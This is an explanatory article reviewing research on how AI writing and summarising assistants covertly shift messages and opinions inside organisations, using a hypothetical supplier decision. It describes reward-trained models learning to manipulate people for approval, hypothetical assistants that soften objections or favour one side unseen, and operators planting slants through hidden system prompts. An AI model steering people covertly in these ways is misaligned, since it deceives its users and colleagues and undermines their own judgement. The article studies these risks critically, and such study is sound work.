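# Hidden steering by AI systems that mediate communication inside organizations

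## AI between colleagues, and what counts as hidden steering

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. This definition follows *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), written when the everyday examples were autocorrect and Gmail's Smart Reply, which offers three short answers to an incoming email. Office software now contains language models, programs that have learned patterns from a very large body of text and can produce new text in reply to a request. Microsoft 365 Copilot combines such models with a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts. People in more than a million companies use it, according to the Microsoft researchers Counts, Chen and colleagues in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026).

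Here, an assistant is any AI feature that suggests, rewrites or summarises messages between people. The operator is the company or department that configures it, not the people who use it. Hidden steering is a consistent push on messages or decisions in one direction, intended or not, that the people affected do not know about. An assistant could be a source of hidden steering because it handles the messages of many colleagues.

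Suppose seven people in a company are choosing between two suppliers, A and B, by email. Some lean towards A, some towards B, and a couple are undecided. All seven write their emails with the same AI assistant, set up by the IT department. If one email comes out slightly warmer about A than its writer meant, probably nobody notices, and on its own it hardly matters. But if the assistant tends to phrase things in A's favour, it can do so in everyone's emails, and the effect will not cancel out as seven people's own quirks of phrasing roughly might.

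### Where an assistant can act

People are most familiar with AI that helps them write messages. For example, one of the seven colleagues writes that A's delivery record is a bit of a worry although the price is good, and asks the AI for a tidier version. Hancock et al. classify such tools along several dimensions, including how much of the message the AI changes, how far it acts without supervision, and what goal it optimises the message for, such as sounding trustworthy or dominant. A spelling correction and a complete draft from three keywords are both AI-mediated communication. In both cases, the writer can still read the result and reject it before sending.

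There is no such check when AI summarizes messages for a reader. Suppose another member of the group comes back from leave, finds forty emails about the suppliers and asks for a summary. The colleagues who wrote those emails never learn how the summary represented them. The reader could open the originals, but asked for a summary to avoid doing that. Hancock and colleagues noted in 2020 that most tools served senders, and they expected tools for receivers to follow. Meeting recaps are now an ordinary example. A product manager at Microsoft describes staff using them to catch up on what they missed. Checking a recap may also become harder. Microsoft (2026) announced recaps in its Teams meeting software that leave no saved transcript or recording, with release planned from October 2026. They are meant to satisfy companies' compliance policies, but a person who doubts such a recap can compare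 it only with other people's memories.

An AI system can also take part in a group discussion itself. One such system, a facilitator, posts messages to help the discussion along, for instance by listing the arguments so far or suggesting a vote. Strictly, a facilitator falls outside the definition above, because Hancock and colleagues exclude bots that represent no one, such as Apple's Siri, and a facilitator represents no single member of the group. It still belongs in the same inquiry because its posts can affect which members' points the others take up.

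### How many workers use one

Roughly half of American workers use AI at work, though estimates are lower when surveys ask about more frequent use or only about chatbots. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers surveyed in March 2026 had used it on the job for at least one of eleven tasks. In Gallup's running poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of employees in August said they used it at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% use it for work at least monthly, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work.

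Much of this use involves messages and documents. The Census Bureau found that 32% of workers had used AI to write communications, documentation or instructions, and 31% to interpret, translate or summarise information. The second figure was 46% among workers with a bachelor's degree and 16% among those with no more than a high school diploma, so the national average understates this use in offices where most workers have degrees. Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, that writing and editing is the most common purpose among employees who use AI, at 51%.

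The use of AI for reading is harder to measure. Counts and colleagues classified 175,274 requests that people made in Copilot's chat window during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter concerned editing text, while summarising, planning and meetings together made up about 7%. The data exclude requests made outside the chat window, such as when someone has Outlook summarise an email thread. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 39% of people whose job includes reading work documents used AI for it. The evidence on meeting notes is thinner. A 2025 commercial survey by Software Finder found that 19% of workers frequently generated them with AI, and Tech.co, reporting on the same survey, added that 29% had used AI notes or summaries to skip a meeting.

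Workers also keep most of what AI gives them. Epoch AI's respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. This is only limited evidence of inattention, since a minor edit could restore an objection the AI had softened, but it leaves plenty of room for a small slant to survive. In a Gallup survey, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, which makes a shared assistant plausible. But all these figures count individuals, so we can't tell from them how many teams are in the position of the seven.

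### Three sources of steering

A push in one direction can begin as a bias that nobody chose. Cornell researchers found that Smart Reply, an early example, made overly positive suggestions. In 2020, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported on an experiment by Hannah Mieczkowski with 35 pairs of strangers, in which one member of each pair told the other by text message how to arrange a set of shapes. In half the pairs, the person giving instructions had to use Smart Reply, and wrote more positively than those without it. The results were preliminary, and the task differed from workplace decisions such as choosing a supplier. More recently, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied political texts in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They compared models from three developers and found that all three changed readers' impressions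 of the writer in the same direction on nearly every measure. They interpret this as a general property of current writing assistance that no single developer designed.

A bias like this can favour one supplier even if the assistant applies it equally to both. If the assistant makes every email a little more cheerful, and most of the complaints in the thread are about A's late deliveries, the change in tone will soften more complaints about A than about B, which helps A.

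An operator's instruction is a more direct cause. Operators give the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which users normally do not see. An operator might use it to request a formal tone, or to have the assistant mention the company's existing contract with A whenever suppliers come up. Whoever wrote the contract instruction may have thought of it as routine. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) traced a slant in a feature of the social network X to a single guideline of this kind.

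In a workplace, unlike on a social network, the employer has every right to tell its staff to prefer A. It can do so in a memo, which the seven can then dispute. When the same preference reaches them only through the wording of one another's emails, they take it for their colleagues' opinion. Hancock raised the underlying worry in the Stanford HAI article, asking of an assistant that belongs to Google, "does it have a separate interest adverse to my interest?" In an office, the question applies to both the vendor and the employer.

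The remaining source is training on a reward. After a model has learned from text, developers typically score its outputs, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more of the kinds that score well. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, so an output can score well without being what they want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained on approval has an incentive to obtain it by any available means, including manipulation. The paper's possible example is the authoritative tone that models often keep when they are wrong, which may have persuaded the people scoring them. An office assistant whose developer rewarded it whenever an email thread ended in agreement could learn to tone down objections, even if nobody instructed it to. Agreement would then be its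 objective, which here means whatever a system is trained or instructed to achieve.

These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Röttger and colleagues found that the changes writers minded least also tended to be the largest. Training on approval would produce that pattern, but so might a habit learned from well-edited text on the internet. The difference matters when someone tries to fix the problem. Anyone with access to the system prompt can find and delete a line about supplier A, but a tendency that came from training isn't written there, and an instruction against it may not be enough. Tsirtsis and colleagues told their models to preserve the voice and meaning of each text, and the edits still shifted its position.

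### The marks of manipulation

Hidden steering overlaps with manipulation, whose definition philosophers still dispute. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that existing definitions draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and discuss the problems with each, but they do not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence something if its actions can raise its training reward by changing that thing. An assistant rewarded when writers accept its drafts has an incentive to influence how writers feel when they read them, for example by making them feel sharper than they are. Longer horizons create more incentives, since a system rewarded over months can gain from changing a person gradually. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never have discovered it in training.

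Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. One test for intent, which they take from Kenton and colleagues, is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose praise for A started making the seven less likely to accept a draft. An assistant that switched to praising B would seem to be pursuing acceptance, while one that kept making every sentence about A warmer would more likely be acting out of habit. There is no agreed way to run this test on a language model or to decide how much planning counts as intent.

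Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A person may not know how the developer trained the assistant, what the operator told it, or that an assistant was involved at all. The last of these is not unusual, since Kemp found that one in five employees is unsure whether their organisation has integrated AI. Asking people whether they noticed anything is also not fully reliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

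To show that the push towards A harmed the company, someone must know what the seven would have chosen without it and judge A to be the worse choice. People change their minds in any long discussion, often for the better, so a change of mind is not evidence of harm.

Of these four marks, hidden steering requires only covertness. It doesn't require intent, because covertness depends on what the seven people know, while intent depends on the process inside the system. A uniformly cheerful assistant plans nothing, yet the people it affects may be entirely unaware of its effect. Carroll and colleagues have good reason to include intent, since without it a single accident would count as manipulation. Here, single accidents are ruled out by requiring that the push be consistent, which can be measured from texts alone. Hidden steering doesn't require harm either, since the group was steered even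 if A really is the better supplier.

Other definitions are narrower. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which fits the planted line about A's contract but not the cheerful habit. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two very closely. That warning is fair, because an assistant that openly favoured A could still do damage. But the seven could at least discount what it wrote.

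### Help that the user asked for

Much of what assistants do is influence people at a user's request. One of the seven writes in favour of B and tells the assistant to make the email more persuasive. Carroll and colleagues count an influence as persuasion, not manipulation, when the person being influenced knows about it and meaningfully assents to it. The writer here does both, so there is no hidden steering of the writer.

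Unlike the writer, the six readers agreed to nothing and may not know that an assistant was involved. But colleagues have long asked each other to sharpen memos, and readers expect an email in favor of B to argue for it well. The writer chose the direction and can be asked to defend it, so it would be odd to call this steering by the assistant, even if the help makes the readers' job harder.

The problem begins when the assistant adds something the request did not cover. A writer who asks for a "more persuasive" email wants a stronger case, but the choice of supplier is still theirs. If the assistant turns a mild preference for B into a flat rejection of A, it has changed the writer's position as well as the prose. The assistant could also steer the group in a way that no single writer could detect. Suppose all seven ask for more persuasive emails, and the assistant does excellent work for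 those who favour A and merely competent work for those who favour B. Each writer gets what they asked for, and someone would have to compare the drafts and finished versions of all seven to see the push towards A.

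## What assistants change when they rewrite and summarise text

The most direct way to look for a slant is to compare a text before and after an AI system has handled it. For example, the email that reaches the group might favour supplier A more than its writer's draft did. A single difference like this proves little, because editing is meant to change text. The evidence is stronger if the AI changes more than the writer would have, or if its changes to many different texts all lean in the same direction.

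### Essays that students and AI models both revised

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for both signs in 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in a piece suitable for a local newspaper, then revised it after an expert gave written feedback. These revisions show how people edit without AI. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections only, completion of an unfinished essay, and expansion of the existing ideas.

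The researchers compared the results using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each essay can then be plotted as a point, and each revision as an arrow from the first draft to the second. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region where no student's essay lay. Requests to complete or expand an essay produced the longest arrows, but the shifts were still large when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

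An arrow on such a map could reflect a new argument or just new wording, and word counts suggest the wording changed a lot. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and used 57 to 90% more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even in minimal edits, the models removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns. In an email, this could turn "I'm worried about A's deliveries" into "A's deliveries are a concern", which no longer shows who is worried. The models also used 37 to 54% more positive emotional words and 24 to 38% more negative ones.

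Sometimes the assistant changed the argument itself. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's judgment. It kept the statement that America is not ready, but dropped the "perhaps" and added that this holds until the country can introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence barely makes sense, because it gives a reason for adopting the cars as a reason for waiting. The same error in the supplier thread would turn a reservation about A into an endorsement of A with advice to wait.

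Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, and that the essays shifted towards supporting self-driving cars. Their evidence for this is a qualitative reading and examples, which is weaker than their evidence for the size of the edits. The grammar-only requests are also harder to interpret because the models received expert feedback on claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model asked to fix grammar also had a list of larger faults. This probably explains only part of the rewriting, since the changes in emotional language were larger when the researchers left the feedback out.

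The same team ran a trial in which 100 people recruited online wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The team randomly assigned 45 of them to write unaided and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 were classed as using it lightly or not at all, because they reported that it had produced less than 40% of their text and the chat logs were consistent with that. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote unaided.

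However, the study randomised only access to the model, and participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness has more reason to let an AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure does not come from that comparison.

The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs. If office workers react in the same way, few will complain. But office workers know more about their suppliers than most people know about money and happiness, and they have more reason to check what goes out under their name. A drift towards neutral would not obviously help either supplier, though it would help A if the people who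 objected to A relied most on the assistant.

### Measuring a push in one direction

The map of embeddings does not separate a drift towards neutral from a drift towards support for self-driving cars, but Tsirtsis and colleagues built a measure that does. They used two existing collections of texts labelled for or against. One has short Twitter posts on six topics and the other has single-sentence arguments on eight, with abortion in both, for a total of 13 topics. Nine models from five families improved the posts and turned the arguments into posts. In the system prompt, the researchers told the models to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". For each text they worded the request in three ways, such as asking for a more polished or a more engaging version, and collected five answers to each wording, so every model rewrote every text fifteen times.

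The researchers first gave each text a stance score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the texts in favour and, separately, of the texts against, which gave two reference points. A new text scores close to 1 if it is much nearer to the "in favour" point, and about 0.5 if it is equally near to both. They repeated this with five embedding models and averaged the scores, giving more weight to the models that had done better on texts with known labels. The combined classifier picked the right side for about 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments. On the posts, its accuracy ranged from 82% for feminism to 92% for climate change.

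The bias in each pair is then the score of the rewritten version minus the score of the original. One Twitter user wrote that wanting to make the world better for everyone apparently "makes me ugly", and added a feminist hashtag. The post scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B returned a version about being proud and "unapologetically beautiful", which scored 0.965, giving a bias of +0.261. The writer is a feminist in both versions, but the rewrite loses the wry tone.

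One pair could be a fluke, so the researchers averaged over many, taking up to 200 posts from each side of each topic. The balance matters because an assistant might make every post more emphatic, which would raise the stance scores of posts in favour and lower those of posts against. With equal numbers of each, these changes would roughly cancel, leaving directional bias, which is the average change in stance score.

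They estimated this average with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression for data with repeated measurements. Fifteen rewrites of one post are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence, since a post that is easy to misread may be misread every time. The model therefore gives each text and each wording of the request its own adjustment:

*y − x = average bias + effect of the original side + adjustment for the text + adjustment for the wording + noise*

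The researchers counted a bias as statistically significant if zero fell outside the 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the average under the model.

On the Twitter posts, Gemma 3 12B had a significant bias on all six topics. It pushed posts in favour of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models had similar biases, though for a few combinations of model and topic the bias was not significant. A push in favour of both Clinton and Trump is hard to explain as a political preference. It looks more like a tendency to write positively about whatever the text mentions, as Smart Reply does.

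These averages leave out every rewrite that ended up on the other side of 0.5, because the researchers assumed that users would not share a post contradicting their own view, though a colleague in a hurry might. Including these cases did not change the overall pattern, but their frequency suggests how far the edits can go. The table shows the percentage of texts that changed sides for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study. The models improved existing posts on the first six topics and drafted posts from arguments on the last four.

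| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | GPT: for → against | GPT: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
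| Nuclear energy | 0.5 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Minimum wage | 1.8 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the position of posts less often on nearly every topic, but it still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts in favour. On the death penalty, both models shifted posts towards opposition instead, so cheerfulness can't fully explain the reversals. Some are probably classifier errors, and others come from missing sarcasm, which people also use in work emails. One user mocked the alarm about ice cracking in summer, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote this as an earnest post about climate action, and the score rose from 0.207 to 0.974.

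A model's stated opinions only partly predict these biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement of its opinion on each topic, and scored the statements the same way as the posts. The correlation between stated opinion and bias was .41, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about .17, so stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in bias.

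Atheism is the clearest exception. The models stated a favourable opinion of it, yet tended to shift posts against it. The paper's examples suggest that the models may write warmly about whatever the text mentions, regardless of the opinions they state. When a user wrote that Jesus "wasn't real", for instance, Gemma returned a post about how his story continues to inspire people. So if a company asks its assistant to compare suppliers A and B and gets a balanced answer, it has learned little about how the assistant changes emails about A.

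The researchers also tested whether their measure responds to a deliberate change in a model's viewpoint. They added a sentence such as "You lean conservative" to the start of Gemma's system prompt and kept the instruction to preserve the user's meaning. The biases moved as expected, and more strongly conservative sentences weakened and even reversed the push in favour of abortion. An operator could evidently set the direction of the edits with a few words.

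The public has argued over these 13 topics for years, and the models have presumably learned from a lot of that argument. They will have seen much less about two suppliers, so neither the size nor the direction of these biases carries over to the seven colleagues. The instruction to preserve meaning also failed, which is more worrying for an office because a careful operator would probably write a similar one.

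### Loss of style and survival of content

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI rewriting leaves the core content of a text intact, which seems to contradict all this. In the study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers from before ChatGPT. They followed a dozen neutral instructions, such as to rephrase a text or improve its grammar.

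They found that the texts were less varied after rewriting. They scored each text for complexity, using features such as the range of its vocabulary, and calculated the variance, or spread, of the scores. Rewriting reduced the variance by a statistically significant 21 to 50% across datasets and models. Not every combination followed this pattern. The abstracts that Llama 3 corrected for grammar became slightly more varied, but the increase was not statistically significant.

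Besides the smaller spread, the researchers found a shift in one direction. They trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten ones. The guesses became less accurate, and the errors leaned one way. To the classifiers, rewritten speeches from the US Congress looked more like the work of older, male and Democratic speakers than the originals had. The shift was large for age and party and small for gender. Colleagues who know each other won't mistake one another's age because of an email, but they do use style to judge how strongly someone feels. A blunt warning about A may carry less weight once it sounds as measured as everyone else's emails.

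To check whether the rewrites preserved the content, Sourati and colleagues compared the embeddings of each original and its rewritten version. They found that 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Four of the researchers also rated the similarity of 20 pairs of Reddit texts, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3.

Part of the disagreement with Abdulhai and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. A similarity score for a whole text mostly reflects its subject and vocabulary, so it would change little if a writer reversed the judgement in the essay on self-driving cars by swapping two words. The map of embeddings has the opposite weakness. A statistical procedure picks its two dimensions because the essays differ most along them, so the map makes differences conspicuous without showing how much they matter to the meaning.

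The texts also differed. Short stories and abstracts rarely take sides, so there is less in them to reverse than in an argumentative essay. Sourati and colleagues also asked only for polishing and rephrasing, while the largest shifts in the student essays came from completion and expansion. Both results can therefore be right. A rewritten email can keep its subject and most of its facts and still lean further towards A. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this lean separately, so their study is the better evidence on steering. An operator who tests an assistant only for similarity of content could easily miss a change in lean.

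### When two people ask for the same email

The wording of a request can also affect what an assistant writes when there is no draft to edit. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was direct and avoided them. The researchers then compared the documents that four models produced in response.

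The hedged requests led to plainer and less formal documents, most clearly for emails and job applications. The documents did not differ in politeness or in a measure of how confident they sounded. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the response, so the models were not simply copying the style of the request. Asking the model to sign off with a typically male or female name had virtually no effect, so a company that checks its assistant for gender bias by swapping names would have missed the effect of hedging.

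A plainer email is not necessarily worse, and many people would rather receive one. Van Koevering and Field worry that such drafts could make women seem less competent, but that depends on how readers react, which they did not test. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because GPT-4 put several of these features into each request and real requests seldom contain them. In the collection the researchers used, only about 5% of full-sentence requests contained hedges and under 1% contained tag questions. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4 and Gemma 2.

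The researchers point out that the results apply to anyone who writes this way. If the colleagues who favour B are less sure of themselves and ask the assistant for help more tentatively, their emails could come back less formal than those of A's supporters.

### What summaries leave out

A summary has to drop most of its source, so anyone who compares it with the original will find something missing. Steering depends on whether the choice of what to keep changes the overall impression, and whether it does so consistently.

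*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86% of cases. Four small or older models summarised 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the pairs whose labels differed. The 21.86% is an average across models and kinds of text. Individual rates ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3 mini, both on reviews.

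Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and few were outright reversals. Interviews almost never switched between positive and negative, and for reviews each kind of reversal occurred in at most 2.2% of summaries. In the interviews, 8.9 to 13.1% of summaries went from negative to neutral and 7.3 to 8.6% from neutral to negative, so the two shifts largely cancel out. The reviews do show a consistent direction, since the most common change was from positive to neutral. These summaries toned down praise, whereas Smart Reply would have added some. The headline figure measures how often sentiment changes, which is not the same as the rate of steering.

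The same researchers checked whether summaries favour the start of a text. They split each source into thirds and compared the summary's embedding with that of each third. In 5.94% of cases the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. That could be reasonable, since people often put their main point first. In an email thread, however, a summary that favours the beginning would give extra weight to the first writer's view of the suppliers.

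People also choose what to emphasise when they summarise, so a fair test of models needs a human baseline. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries written by people. They looked for framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission that affects how readers interpret an event. The models' summaries often contained more framing than the human ones, though the rate varied considerably by topic and was higher for science and public health.

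*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a summary instead of the full text leads to a different decision. The study used 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, all from large US companies. GPT-5.4 mini reduced each text to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models then read either the full text or the summary and rated the investment outlook as bearish, neutral or bullish.

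The outlook changed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them read the full source again. That alone changed the outlook for 7.0% of reports and 5.7% of calls. The summaries account for the difference, roughly 25 percentage points for reports and 19 for calls.

To find what the summaries left out, the researchers split the reports into facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context included the caveats, comparisons and offsetting factors that a reader needs to interpret a result. It made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the outlook, this restored the original outlook in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in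 16 to 19%. The gap was narrower for the calls, which are shorter and lose less context, at 33% with the missing context and 19 to 27% with the other facts.

A colleague returning from leave would need the caveats. "A is cheaper" and "A is cheaper if we order twice as much as last year" support different decisions, yet a summary that keeps only the first half contains no false statement. Instructing the models to preserve such context reduced the changes in outlook from 31.5% to 21.2% for reports, but only from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. The best method in the study generated summaries with two models, checked their disagreements against the source and picked the better summary, but it still changed the outlook for about a fifth of the texts.

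Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries made companies look better than the original text did, while others made them look worse. Coworkers who use the same summariser would therefore all read summaries slanted the same way.

None of these summary studies used a company's own email threads or meeting notes. The interviews and earnings calls are transcripts of people talking, but the speakers aren't trying to reach a joint decision. In a meeting recap, the treatment of disagreement would matter most. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which summaries of opinions amplified the majority and weakened the minority. They also cite work suggesting that models may suppress minority views by quietly resolving disagreements. If meeting recaps do the same, they would make the two people who prefer B seem more isolated than they are.

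### From changed text to changed minds

In most of these comparisons, nobody had the chance to accept or reject the AI's version. Neither the students nor the people who wrote the Twitter posts saw how the models had changed their text. A writer who reads the result before sending it might notice a reversed judgement, but may not notice that a word like "perhaps" has been removed.

Classifiers and language models, rather than people, made nearly all the judgements of stance, sentiment and investment outlook, and their scores don't translate directly into readers' impressions. The feminist post's score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, but a person might see a committed feminist in both versions and react to them in the same way. Removing a "perhaps" may barely change a stance score but still make a colleague sound certain. Readers may also know that an assistant polished the email and discount its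 enthusiasm. Comparing texts can show that the emails about A became warmer, but it takes tests with people to find out whether anyone notices, or chooses A because of it.

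## Experiments on writers who use an assistant

An assistant can influence the person writing a message before anyone else reads it. If it keeps offering one of the seven colleagues reasons to choose supplier A, that colleague may send a more favorable email about A than they would have written alone, and may come to like A more. Researchers have tested both effects with autocomplete, which suggests the next words while someone types.

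### An assistant with an opinion

The basic design comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They recruited 1,506 Americans online and asked them to write a short reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good when helping half of these writers, and that it is bad when helping the other half. When a writer paused for a second or two, a suggested continuation appeared in grey after their words, much as in Gmail or Outlook. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key or keep typing.

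Writers with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. All the writers then gave their own views in a survey, and 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

People's views changed less than their writing did. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary anyway. The writing shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the survey answers shifted by about 0.2, which psychologists usually call a small effect. In the supplier example, the emails would change more than the colleagues' preferences.

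The experiment covered only one topic. The researchers didn't ask about opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not track how any one person's opinion changed. They also couldn't tell whether opinions would have changed as much if people had only read the same arguments, without writing with the assistant.

### Two later experiments

Some of the same researchers addressed these gaps in two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, and again found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position.

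Dolan (2026), in the PsyPost article *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the designs of the experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote unaided, another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

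According to Dolan, the people with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers, on a five-point scale. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* explains that 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, so the difference is nearly a quarter of the distance from "not sure" to a firm yes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against a person's view moved that view by 0.49 points, also on a five-point scale. The topics and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that autocomplete can be about as persuasive as an open argument.

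The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. That is plausible, but some of the extra effect could come from repeated exposure, since a person can skim a list once and forget it, whereas autocomplete shows them an argument each time they stop to think.

Dolan writes that the shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could also describe an average over everyone who had the assistant. She added that mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough. If so, an assistant could influence even a colleague who never accepts its suggestions.

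The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed. They assigned each person one of four topics (the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking) and used GPT-4 to make the suggestions. When a participant in the death penalty group typed "In my view", for instance, the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the attitudes of unaided writers didn't shift in this way.

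The researchers warned some of these writers beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither measure reduced the shift, which surprised the team because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Knowing that an assistant is biased doesn't seem to enable writers to correct for it. However, a null result can't exclude a small benefit, and Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion.

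### Why writers seldom notice

Williams-Ceci and colleagues report that most participants were unaware of both the bias and its influence. According to Science News, roughly three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the Jakesch experiment, only 10% of writers who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced.

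These figures probably overstate how unaware people were. The question covered two things at once, and someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible could easily have agreed. The researchers also sorted writers by the opinion they remembered having before the task, but asked for it only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly affected the answers.

When asked about the assistant's influence, 34% of the writers who agreed with it said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. Some of the people who denied any influence were presumably right, since an average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by a whole point and the others not at all. But those who moved would not easily be able to tell, because they never saw what they would have written alone.

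Interviews suggest another reason. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found that people felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. One participant cited the suggestions they had turned down as evidence that they hadn't been influenced. Another saw that the text had moved away from an originally neutral position, but was comfortable with that because they felt they had chosen each step freely. Being able to reject suggestions doesn't let writers control which ones they are shown.

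### Judging ideas instead of recalling them

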